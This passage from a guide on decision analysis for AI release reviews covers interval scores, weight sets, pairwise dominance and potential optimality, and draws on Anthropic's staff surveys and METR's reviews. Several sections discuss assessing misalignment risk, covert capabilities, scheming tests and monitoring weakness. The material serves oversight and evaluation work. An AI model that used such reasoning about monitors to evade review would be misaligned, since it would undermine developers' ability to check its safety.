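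METR rated the follow-ups a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey, but METR found no reason in the summaries Anthropic shared to suspect strong pressure. It took a similar view of the survey's wording, which it thought could nudge people toward understating what the model could do. The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

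METR was more worried that the staff might be poor judges of the matter even with neutral wording. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. METR was especially skeptical that people could estimate what better tools would get out of a model they had hardly used. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction, so even a precise answer to the survey's question would not have ruled out that danger.

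METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Anthropic didn't have those months of use to draw on when it decided to release the model, so the later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't make the survey a sound basis for it.

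METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, more neutral wording and a record of how much access each person had to the model. A panel that works with ranges could also ask everyone for a lowest and a highest percentage, then ask them all the same follow-up questions.

### What happened to the survey

Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April, with 18 participants. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company suspects these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but that it did not hold one this time. The published figures therefore kept the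 disagreement, which makes them more useful for building a range. Samples this small still can't reliably track how fast models are improving. Five of the 18 participants gave a worrying answer, compared with five of 16 in the first round on Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was far more capable.

By then the survey mattered less to the decision. Anthropic's new threshold concerned whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress. To judge this, the company relied mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's impressions from talking to employees and watching their work. It acknowledged that this basis was hard to show to outsiders.

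Anthropic reported no replacement survey in its assessments of AI research ability for Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July or Fable 5.1 in September. Each time, it ruled out replacement mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to being able to take over their jobs. For Fable 5, it published examples of failures from the 886 uses. It gave no examples for Opus 5 and described Fable 5.1's failures only in general terms.

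Dropping the survey removed the leading question but also the individual answers. "Not close" is a single verdict with no range, and a reader can't tell whether any staff disagreed.

Outside testing partly makes up for this. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic quotes an assessment that METR made before the release. METR combined its own tests with benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview helped them when they earlier reported being about four times as productive on average. That kind of error makes a model look more capable, whereas the wording of the Opus 4.6 survey may have made that model look less capable. A panel that distrusts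 its raters' estimates therefore can't correct them by moving every range in the same direction. It has to widen the ranges at both ends until it knows whether the estimates are too high or too low.

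## Setting weights when reviewers disagree about what matters

Raters who agree on every score can still disagree about how much risk a given user benefit justifies. The panel can allow a range of weights, as it does for scores, but the raters first have to agree on what a weight means.

### What a weight measures

*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) defines a criterion's weight as the relative importance of moving from the worst level on that criterion to the best. To measure this directly with swing weighting, each rater imagines an option that scores 0 on everything and picks the criterion they would most like to raise to 100. The rater gives that criterion 100 points, then gives each of the others points based on how much they value a full rise on it by comparison. If misuse safety gets 100 points and the other two criteria get 75 each, dividing by the total of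 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which are the weights used for the midpoint totals.

A rater who says "safety matters most" must also specify how big a change in safety they mean before the panel can set a weight. Suppose the panel adopts a floor of 50 for misuse safety, drops general release, and redraws the scale so that the old 50 becomes the new 0. Moving from the bottom to the top of the new scale covers half the old distance, so it gets 50 weighting points instead of 100. The weights become 0.25 for misuse safety and 0.375 for each of the other criteria. Misuse safety now has the smallest weight instead of the largest, even though the raters care about misuse as much as before. Keeping the old weights with the new scale would count misuse safety twice as heavily against the other criteria as the raters intended.

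The phrase is also ambiguous when a scorecard has more than one safety criterion. The running example allows weights of 0.30 for misuse safety and 0.35 for each of the other two criteria. User benefit then has more weight than misuse safety, but less than the two safety criteria combined, which have 0.65. A rater who insists that safety matters most might accept or reject these weights, depending on whether they meant the safety criteria together or each one separately.

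Even careful questions may not produce one true weight. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* cites experiments in which different ways of asking led to different weights. Salo, Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2008), in *Decision support by interval smart/swing*, therefore let people answer with ranges and choose which criterion to compare the others with. A rater who understands user benefit best might say that, compared with a full rise in user benefit, a full rise in misuse safety is worth 1 to 2 times as much and a full rise in misalignment safety 1 to 1.5 times as much. The weight of misuse safety could then be from about 0.29 to 0.50, and that of user benefit from about 0.22 to 0.33.

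### Statements that define a weight set

Raters can narrow the weights in other ways too. Salo and Hämäläinen list five kinds of statement, shown here with w₁ for misuse safety, w₂ for misalignment safety and w₃ for user benefit:

| Kind | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Misuse safety counts at least as much as user benefit | w₁ ≥ w₃ |
| Ranking with a margin | Its weight is higher by at least 0.05 | w₁ − w₃ ≥ 0.05 |
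| Ratio bound | It counts at least 1.5 times as much | w₁ ≥ 1.5w₃ |
| Interval | Its weight is between 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.30 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.50 |
| Ranked difference | It exceeds misalignment safety by at least as much as misalignment safety exceeds user benefit | w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₂ − w₃ |

Each statement removes some combinations of weights, and the weight set is whatever remains. All five statements are linear constraints, so ordinary linear programming can handle them.

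Sometimes people cannot even rank all the criteria. Salo and Punkka's RICH method (2003) lets a rater say that a criterion is among the three most important without giving its exact rank. Punkka and Salo (2004), in *Preference Programming with Incomplete Ordinal Information*, extended the idea to scores, so a rater can also say that two options are among the three best on cost. Punkka and Salo (2013), in a paper of the same title, suggest that such statements can be particularly helpful to groups that struggle to agree on numbers.

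These looser statements can produce a weight set with a gap in it. Suppose a rater says that either misuse safety or user benefit is the most important criterion. Weights of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) both fit, but their midpoint, (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), makes misalignment safety the most important and contradicts the statement. On a short scorecard, the analyst can split the set into a part where misuse safety ranks first and a part where user benefit does, and test each. Longer scorecards can have many such parts, so Punkka and Salo use mixed integer linear programming, which can represent choices between alternatives as well as ordinary constraints.

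A rater may also make statements that no weights can satisfy. If misuse safety counts at least twice as much as user benefit, and user benefit has a weight of at least 0.30, misuse safety needs at least 0.60. That leaves at most 0.10 for misalignment safety, so the rater can't also give it 0.20. The analyst can ask the rater to withdraw or change a statement, but Salo and Hämäläinen warn that this may undermine confidence in the remaining answers. Alternatively, before each new question, software can show the rater which answers would be consistent with the earlier ones.

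Contradictions between raters need different treatment. If one rater thinks misuse safety should count at least twice as much as user benefit and another thinks it should count no more than user benefit, neither has made a mistake. But the only weights that satisfy both statements give these two criteria zero weight and misalignment safety all of it, which neither rater asked for. The panel should record a separate weight set for each rater and decide how to combine them.

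### Reducing a weight set to its corners

A weight set usually contains infinitely many combinations, but the analyst needs to check only a few of them. Take a pure ranking of the three criteria, with misuse safety first, misalignment safety second and user benefit third. The weights that fit this ranking form a triangle with these corners:

(1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

At the first corner, only the top criterion counts. At the second, the top two count equally, and at the third, all three do. Every other combination that fits the ranking is a mixture of these corners, in the proportions

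w₁ − w₂, 2(w₂ − w₃) and 3w₃

The proportions add up to 1, and the ranking ensures that none is negative. For weights of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the proportions are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

An option's total is a weighted sum, so when the weights are a mixture of the corners, its lead over another option is the same mixture of its leads at the corners. An option that leads at every corner therefore leads everywhere in the set. With the midpoint scores, staged release leads general release by 45, 32.5 and about 18 points at the three corners, so the ranking of the criteria is enough to put it ahead. It trails hold by 22.5 and 15 points at the first two corners and leads it by 10 at the third, so the raters would have to give more than a ranking to settle that comparison.

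A pure ranking is often too weak because it allows user benefit to have no weight at all. The running example's intervals rule that out. To find their corners, the analyst sets two of the weights to their upper or lower limits, calculates the third, and keeps the result if the third weight is within its own interval. Six of the twelve possibilities survive:

| Misuse safety | Misalignment safety | User benefit |
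|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

### Combining the weights of disputing parties

Suppose the developer's security team wants weights of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and its product team wants (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). With the midpoint scores, hold beats staged release by 1.5 points under the security team's weights, but staged release wins by 11.6 points under the product team's.

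The panel could average the two sets of weights, which gives (0.40, 0.325, 0.275) and puts staged release ahead by about 5 points. Averaging always produces a single set of weights, but it gives more influence to whichever side has more raters. If the product team sends three people and the security team sends one, the lead grows to about 8 points, although nobody has offered a new argument. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the security team claimed weights of (0.80, 0.20, 0), the average of the two teams' weights would put hold ahead by about 4 points.

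Alternatively, the panel could allow every weight that either team holds, together with all the mixtures between them. Staged release is then ahead under some allowed weights and behind under others, so the comparison is unresolved. A team gains nothing by sending more people with the same view. But each team can block a result by itself, and a rater with extreme weights can block almost any result. This mostly helps whoever benefits from a stalemate. In a release review, a model that nobody has agreed to release stays with the developer's staff, which is the "hold" option in the running example.

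The mixtures don't make agreement harder to reach, because if the teams share the same scores and an option is ahead under each team's weights, it is also ahead under every mixture. The panel can therefore promise that any later compromise on weights won't change the result. Averaging would show only that the option won under one particular compromise.

*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* considers a middle course, in which each group member's weight can vary but must stay below half of the total, so that no one can dictate the winner. In its example, five doctoral students rated 20 Portuguese cities as sites for a company workshop. Three cities came first in at least some simulations when the weights could vary freely, but only two did under the cap.

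The cap can remove a veto when the disagreement is mild. Suppose a third team in the running example wants weights of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), under which staged release scores 6.75 points higher than hold. If no team can have more than half the importance, the corners of the combined set are the averages of each pair of teams' weights. Staged release is ahead at all three corners, by about 3, 5 and 9 points, so the security team can no longer block it. But that team could block it again by exaggerating its weights as before. The panel should therefore ask each team to explain its answers to the swing questions, particularly the extreme ones.

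A group could also let its members judge one another's importance. According to *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information*, Salo proposed in 1995 allowing any mixture of the importance weights that members would give each other. This might suit a panel whose members know who has the relevant expertise, but it could also lead them to argue about their colleagues instead of the model.

Salo and Hämäläinen warn that opportunistic members may insist on whichever decision rule favors the option they want. Members could do the same with the method for combining weights, so the panel should choose that method before anyone sees the scores.

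### A published scorecard from seven reviewers

The summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute shows how much weights can matter on a real scorecard. It grades companies, so a good rank doesn't establish that a particular model is safe to release. Seven reviewers gave letter grades in six domains, though not all of them graded every domain. Each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence within a domain. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six results, so each domain has a weight of one sixth.

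Readers may prefer other weights. If any weights are allowed, the weight set has six corners, each with all the weight on one domain. One company therefore outranks another under every possible weighting only if it does at least as well in every domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than all six other companies in every domain, so they rank above those six under any choice of domain weights.

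Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less secure. Anthropic has the better letter grade in four domains, and the two companies have the same grade in risk assessment and existential safety. But companies with the same grade can still differ slightly, and the institute states that OpenAI leads in risk assessment. Someone who cared only about that domain would put OpenAI first.

Putting OpenAI ahead of Anthropic takes quite lopsided weights if the other five domains count equally. The institute appears to round down, since it gives Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 a C+ although B− starts at 2.7. If it rounds domain grades the same way, OpenAI's lead in risk assessment is less than 0.4 points. Since Anthropic leads by 0.38 overall, risk assessment would then need more than half of the total weight to reverse the order. It might need less if most of the remaining weight went to existential safety,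 where Anthropic's lead is too small to show in the letter grades.

Alibaba Cloud and xAI change places more easily. Alibaba Cloud leads overall, 0.87 to 0.65, because it has better grades for current harms and for governance and accountability. xAI has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. If a reader gives 35% of the weight to risk assessment, 25% to safety frameworks and 10% to each of the others, xAI leads by about 0.08 points when the letter grades are converted back into numbers. Their overall ranking therefore depends on whether the reader thinks a developer's assessments and written policies matter more than its record.

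All these tests use average grades. The individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the panel can build a range from the lowest and highest. The published comments show that opinions differed. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research. Readers can't tell how much these opinions affected the grades, or whether reviewers who gave the same grade had compatible reasons. One might have focused on benchmark results and another on harm to users.

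### Agreement for opposite reasons

Raters can even agree on a decision while disagreeing about both its likely effects and which effects would be good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country support the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life, which they would welcome. Others cherish that way of life and support the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this agreement spurious unanimity and argues that an international organization shouldn't treat it as a reason to fund the bridge.

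The same thing can happen on a scorecard. Suppose two raters compare release with hold on just two criteria, safety and benefit. The first thinks release is 50 points worse for safety and 40 points better for benefit, and gives these criteria weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Release is then ahead by

0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 40 = 22

The second rater thinks release is 20 points better for safety, perhaps because defenders could use the model to fix vulnerable software. This rater also thinks it is 30 points worse for benefit, perhaps because staff could use the time to build something more useful. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, release is ahead by

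0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−30) = 10

Both raters favor release. But if the panel averages their scores and their weights, release is 15 points worse for safety and 5 points better for benefit, and each criterion has a weight of 0.5. The result is −5, so hold wins. This happens because the raters differ on both scores and weights, and the averages also reflect combinations that neither rater holds:

| | First rater's weights | Second rater's weights |
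|---|---|---|
| First rater's scores | +22 | −32 |
| Second rater's scores | −20 | +10 |

The average of these four numbers is exactly −5. Someone who trusted the first rater's scores and the second rater's weights would strongly prefer hold. If the panel also allows one rater's safety score to be combined with the other's benefit score, release's lead over hold ranges from −46 to +36. Testing every combination of scores and weights therefore doesn't settle the choice, even though both raters have decided.

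Mongin's reasoning supports leaving it open. An outside decision maker needs a reason to prefer one option, and the fact that others prefer it isn't one. If the only reasons are theirs, and those conflict, the decision maker needs another principle to choose between them. Mongin adds that spurious unanimity doesn't justify the opposite choice either, so the −5 is no more a reason to hold the model than the two votes are a reason to release it.

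Mongin shows that unanimity can mislead even if we respect it only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind it. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and few white ones, and see only their own. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both should conclude that the total is even, because each would say "odd" only after drawing a white ball, so both balls must be white. In a release review, two raters might each have found a different flaw in the safeguards and judged release acceptable because a backup could cope with one flaw, without knowing that there are two. Mongin's pair could correct their mistake by telling each other their answers, and the raters might both change their minds if they compared findings.

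Some people would still respect the raters' agreement. One argument for this is democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions get their legitimacy from the people. On this view, citizens' unanimous decisions should be carried out, and citizens don't have to give a shared justification for them. Mongin accepts that spurious unanimity is probably a problem for this principle too, but not one serious enough to call it into question. However, the principle concerns what people decide, whereas Mongin's criticism concerns what they prefer. The principle also fits a release review poorly, because the raters decide on behalf of users and everyone else the model might harm.

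Economists of the "ex post" school would respect some of these agreements, because they reject the appeal to unanimity only when people assign different probabilities to the outcomes. They would therefore dismiss the first bridge example but not Mongin's second, in which everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics want the old way of life to end and dislike the convenience for the poor, while sentimentalists want the convenience and regret losing the old way of life. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the good outweighs the bad. Mongin still sees no reason for an observer to go along with them, since someone who disliked both effects would oppose the bridge.

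A more practical reply is that overruling both raters would leave the panel with a decision that neither thinks is right. That is a good reason not to hold the model just because of the averaged numbers. But if the panel can still talk, discussing the raters' disagreement is better than following or overruling their votes. In the example, the raters disagree about whether release would make people safer, and evidence about how attackers and defenders would use the model could change one rater's vote.

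Disagreement about weights is a less serious problem when reviewers agree on the scores. If two reviewers weight those scores differently but both prefer release, every compromise between their weights also favors release. Their reasons still differ, but settling that disagreement wouldn't change the decision.

### When reviewers accept a conclusion but not the case for it

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment because they probably lacked strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm that misalignment could otherwise cause.

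METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

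This was a disagreement about evidence, so changing the weight of misalignment safety would not resolve it. It was milder than the one over Mongin's bridge, because METR accepted one of Anthropic's reasons and doubted the others. Two raters with these views might give the same model the same score for misalignment safety. But if the next model were much more capable, METR's main reason for reassurance would weaken, while Anthropic could still point to its safeguards and training. A panel that recorded only the scores would have no warning that the raters were about to disagree.

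In November, METR examined another part of the same report with much greater access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. Raters can agree that a model is safe now and still disagree about whether it has reached the point where its developer should take more precautions. A panel that needs both answers should ask for them separately, since a shared safety score won't reveal a dispute about the threshold.

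## Running the dominance test

Once a panel has its score ranges and its set of possible weights, it can compare the options two at a time. For each pair, it finds the combination of scores and weights that is worst for one option and checks whether that option still scores higher than the other.

### Finding the smallest lead

Suppose option A has scores a₁ to aₙ and option B has scores b₁ to bₙ. A's lead over B is the difference between their totals:

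L = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Dominance in the sense used so far, also called pairwise dominance, means that L is never negative and is sometimes positive. To test for it, the analyst finds the smallest possible value of L. If that value is above zero, A dominates B. If it is zero, A dominates B only if A is ahead under some other combination. If it is negative, B wins under at least one allowed combination.

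The analyst can deal with the scores before the weights. No weight is negative, so lowering one of A's scores or raising one of B's can never help A. The smallest lead therefore uses A's lowest score and B's highest score on every criterion, whatever the weights. For staged release against general release, this gives:

| | Staged release, lowest | General release, highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
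| Misuse safety | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| Misalignment safety | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| User benefit | 70 | 90 | −20 |

It remains to find the allowed weights that are worst for staged release. With w₁ for misuse safety, w₂ for misalignment safety and w₃ for user benefit, the problem is to minimize

25w₁ + 5w₂ − 20w₃

subject to

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1
0.30 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.50, 0.20 ≤ w₂ ≤ 0.40, 0.20 ≤ w₃ ≤ 0.35

This is a linear program only because the scores are already fixed. Otherwise the analyst would be multiplying unknown weights by unknown scores, which is a harder problem.

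When each weight simply has a lower and an upper limit, there is also a shortcut. *Strict preference and sensitivity analysis in additive utility functions with interval data* (2004) shows that analysts can solve such cases efficiently, and a short one needs only pencil and paper. Give every criterion its lowest allowed weight, which uses up 0.70 of the total here. Then give the remaining 0.30 to the criteria where staged release does worst. User benefit takes 0.15 and reaches its limit of 0.35. Misalignment safety takes the other 0.15. The worst weights are therefore 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and the smallest lead is

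0.30 × 25 + 0.35 × 5 − 0.35 × 20 = 2.25

Staged release beats general release by at least 2.25 points, so the panel can rule out general release.

Checking the six corners of the weight set gives the same answer. According to Punkka (2012), in *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis*, many early methods worked this way, and analysts turned to linear programs as computers became more powerful. Corners are still useful on a short scorecard because they show how the lead changes with the weights. The table below gives the smallest lead at each corner for three comparisons:

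| Weights (misuse, misalignment, benefit) | Staged over general | Staged over hold | Hold over staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 7.50 | −11.50 | −22.00 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 10.00 | −18.50 | −15.50 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 8.00 | −17.00 | −17.00 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 3.50 | −8.50 | −25.00 |
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 2.25 | −5.00 | −28.25 |
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | 5.25 | −7.25 | −26.00 |

Staged release could score as much as 18.5 points below hold or as much as 28.25 points above it. Neither option dominates the other, so the test rules out neither, and the panel will need another way to choose between them.

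Jiménez-Martín, Mateos and Fernández del Pozo (2016), in *Dominance Measuring Methods for the Selection of Cleaning Services*, collect the smallest leads in what they call a dominance matrix. For the running example, it looks like this:

| | Over general release | Over staged release | Over hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | – | −43 | −45 |
| Staged release | 2.25 | – | −18.5 |
| Hold | −11.25 | −28.25 | – |

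The two entries for each pair of options together give the full range of the lead. The most that hold can trail staged release by is also the most that staged release can lead hold by, so staged release's lead over hold runs from −18.5 to 28.25. Its lead over general release runs from 2.25 to 43.

### Why later agreement cannot reverse the result

If the raters later agree on exact numbers inside the ranges, staged release will still beat general release by at least 2.25 points, because the test has already covered that combination. If they only narrow the ranges, the result still can't reverse, because removing combinations can't reduce the smallest lead.

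More information therefore tends to shorten the list of non-dominated options, though an exact tie can lengthen it. Suppose A's smallest lead over B is zero, and the raters settle on exactly the numbers that produce that lead. The two options then tie, and B returns to the list. This can't happen to general release, because the smallest lead over it is above zero. Punkka cites work on the conditions under which the list cannot grow.

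The calculation uses only the two options it compares, so general release would still be dominated if the panel added a fourth option to the review. Removing staged release could change that, because hold doesn't dominate general release, which could beat it by up to 11.25 points. If the panel dropped general release and then discovered that the developer had no practical way to vet organizations for a staged release, it would have to consider general release again, unless a floor had already excluded it. The panel should therefore record which option eliminated which. It doesn't need to reconsider an option if the one that eliminated it is itself dominated later, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C.

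### Why comparing ranges of totals decides less

A panel could instead work out the lowest and highest total for each option and compare those ranges. Under range dominance, one option beats another only if its lowest possible total is at least as high as the other's highest. This test is also called absolute, strong or interval dominance.

Staged release can total as little as 59.5, and general release can total as much as 59.75. The ranges overlap by a quarter of a point, so range dominance doesn't rank either option above the other, even though staged release scores higher under every allowed combination.

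This happens because the two totals rely on different weights:

| Weights (misuse, misalignment, benefit) | Staged release, lowest total | General release, highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 62 | 59.75 |

Staged release gets its lowest score, 59.5, when user benefit has a weight of 0.20, and general release gets its highest, 59.75, when that weight is 0.35. Range dominance compares these two scores even though they use different weights. The raters may not know the right weight, but the same weight applies to both options. Pairwise dominance accounts for this by comparing the options' scores at each possible weight.

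The same distinction matters when people are unsure about probabilities instead of weights. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) compares four investments whose returns depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs, when the evidence only partly fixes the scenarios' probabilities. Range dominance eliminates none of the investments, but comparing each pair under the same probabilities eliminates two.

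Range dominance takes fewer calculations than pairwise dominance. Denœux notes that for n options, range dominance needs 2n calculations, a lowest and a highest total for each option, while pairwise dominance needs n² − n. Both come to six for three options, but for ten options the numbers are 20 and 90. An analyst with a very long list could use range dominance for a first pass, since pairwise dominance would eliminate every option that range dominance does. A release review rarely has enough options for this to matter. The greater danger is that the panel sees a chart of overlapping bars and concludes that the comparison is undecided.

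*Using Intervals for Global Sensitivity and Worst Case Analyses* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Lindstedt, 2004) gives an example from a planning exercise on a hypothetical nuclear accident. The participants compared doing nothing with five ways of protecting the milk supply. The analysts first kept the scores exact and let the ratio between any two weights vary from half to double its original estimate. Under these conditions, supplying clean fodder throughout dominated the other five options, although its range of total scores overlapped with those of four of them.

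The exercise also shows why a panel should vary scores and weights together. When the analysts kept the weights exact and widened only the scores for social and psychological effects, by a tenth of the scale in each direction, clean fodder dominated all but one of the alternatives. When they widened both the scores and the weights, they could rule out only the option of doing nothing.

The running example behaves similarly. With midpoint scores, staged release trails hold by at most 1.5 points under any allowed weights. With weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, it trails by at most 10 points under any allowed scores. If both scores and weights can vary, it can trail by 18.5 points, which is more than the sum of the two separate shortfalls, because the weights that are worst for staged release widen the gap more when its scores are also at their worst.

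Pairwise dominance can be too cautious, because it lets the scores of the two options vary independently. Suppose the raters are unsure about misuse safety mainly because they don't know how skilled attackers are. Skilled attackers would lower the score for both staged and general release. If the two scores always stayed 45 points apart, the difference on misuse safety would be 45 instead of 25, and the smallest lead would rise from 2.25 to 8.25. When a doubt affects all options alike, Mustajoki and colleagues suggest keeping the scores fixed and expressing the doubt through the criterion's weight. A panel should do this only if it has good reason to think the scores move together, since it is safer to assume they vary independently.

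### How far the weights can move

A panel that has ruled out an option should also know how close the decision was. One way to find out is to calculate the break-even weight, at which the smallest lead reaches zero. Suppose misuse safety keeps its lowest weight of 0.30 and user benefit has weight w₃, which leaves 0.70 − w₃ for misalignment safety. The smallest lead of staged release over general release is then

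25 × 0.30 + 5 × (0.70 − w₃) − 20w₃ = 11 − 25w₃

This is zero when w₃ is 0.44. The panel's upper limit for user benefit is 0.35, so a rater who wants to reopen the case for general release by changing that weight has to argue for a weight above 0.44. If misuse safety has weight w₁, the break-even weight for user benefit is 0.20 + 0.80w₁.

The analyst can also remove one limit at a time to see which ones the result depends on. If the panel drops the lower limit of 0.30 for misuse safety, the upper limits on the other two criteria still keep its weight at 0.25 or more. Staged release then leads by at least 1.25 points, so the raters don't need to argue about whether misuse safety deserves 0.25 or 0.30. If the panel instead drops the upper limit for user benefit, that weight can rise to 0.50 and general release could win by 1.5 points, so this is the limit the raters have to agree on.

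If the weights have no limits, any one criterion could have all the weight. An option then dominates its rival only if, on every criterion, its lowest score is at least as high as the rival's highest. Staged release fails this test because a rater who cared only about user benefit could prefer general release.

Even slight agreement about the weights can change that. Suppose the panel rejects all the numerical limits but accepts that misuse safety counts at least as much as user benefit. The corners of the weight set are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), where staged release leads by at least 25, 5 and 2.5 points. The panel can therefore rule out general release from that one statement, even at the least favorable scores. A panel that finds numerical weights hard to discuss could try a few such statements first.

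The result is less secure against mistakes in the scores. Under the panel's original weight limits, the lowest misuse safety score for staged release could fall from 55 to 47.5 before the lead disappeared, with every other range unchanged. But widening every score range by just 1.125 points at each end would reduce the lead to zero. Since people tend to state ranges that are too narrow, and raters may share the same mistake, a panel shouldn't treat a margin of 2.25 points as comfortable.

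Mustajoki and colleagues also recommend that the analyst find the widest ranges that leave a single non-dominated option, and that the decision maker then consider whether those ranges cover the real uncertainty. This check is useful, but it would be a mistake to adopt the narrower ranges because they produce a clear answer.

### Options that are never best

An option can survive every pairwise comparison and still never be the best choice. Imagine a simpler review with two criteria, exact scores and no limits on the weights:

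| | Safety | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 20 | 90 |
| Limited release | 50 | 50 |
| No release | 90 | 20 |

Limited release beats full release if the weight on safety is above 4/7, and it beats no release if that weight is below 3/7, so neither alternative dominates it. But no weight meets both conditions, so limited release never beats both alternatives at once. It comes closest with equal weights, when it scores 50 points and each alternative scores 55.

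Decision analysts call an option potentially optimal if it comes first, or ties for first, under at least one allowed combination. Limited release is not potentially optimal. This test is stricter than pairwise dominance because the option has to match or beat all its rivals under the same weights. Hazen treated the two tests together in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) and also examined whether a person's statements are consistent.

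A linear program can check for potential optimality. In the version Denœux describes, the analyst looks for the smallest possible sum of the option's shortfalls against its rivals. If that sum is zero, the option is potentially optimal. For limited release, the smallest sum is 10 points. Equal weights, for example, give a shortfall of 5 points against each rival.

*Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) proves that when an option fails this test, some mixture of the other options dominates it. An equal mixture of full release and no release scores 55 on both criteria, which is higher than limited release on each. But a developer can't carry out this mixture. If it tossed a coin between the two, the average score would be 55 on both criteria, but the actual score would be 20 on either safety or benefit.

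An option that is never best can still be worth keeping. Limited release has a total of 50 whatever the weights, while each of its rivals could total 20. Mustajoki and colleagues warn that a potential optimality test may reject such options, which a decision maker worried about the worst case might well prefer. Salo and Hämäläinen say that a method that recommends only potentially optimal options takes "a rather optimistic stance". A safety panel should therefore use the potential optimality test to learn about its options and use pairwise dominance to eliminate them.

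In the running example, the stricter test wouldn't remove any more options. With midpoint scores, staged release ranks first under the product team's weights and the hold option ranks first under the security team's, so both are potentially optimal.

### Starting from example judgments

Some raters find it easier to compare two whole releases than to say how much a criterion should count. For such people, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, developed a method that became a basis of robust ordinal regression. The person compares a few options they know well. The analyst then considers every way of valuing options that agrees with those comparisons, instead of picking just one.

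This produces two kinds of conclusion about the remaining options. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, call A "necessarily" preferred to B if A is at least as good under every valuation that fits the examples, and "possibly" preferred if this holds for at least one such valuation. The analyst checks for a necessary preference by finding A's smallest possible lead over B, and for a possible preference by finding the largest. Necessary preference is close to pairwise dominance, except that the limits on the valuations come from examples.

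Suppose the raters in the running example can't agree on any weights, but they do agree about two imaginary releases. The first scores 60 on all three criteria. The second scores 40 for misuse safety, 60 for misalignment safety and 80 for user benefit. Every rater thinks the first is at least as good. The first is 20 points better on misuse safety and 20 points worse on user benefit, so the judgment implies that

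20w₁ − 20w₃ ≥ 0

Misuse safety must therefore count at least as much as user benefit, and this alone was enough to rule out general release. The analyst can conclude from one example that staged release is necessarily preferred to general release. Staged release and hold are each possibly preferred to the other.

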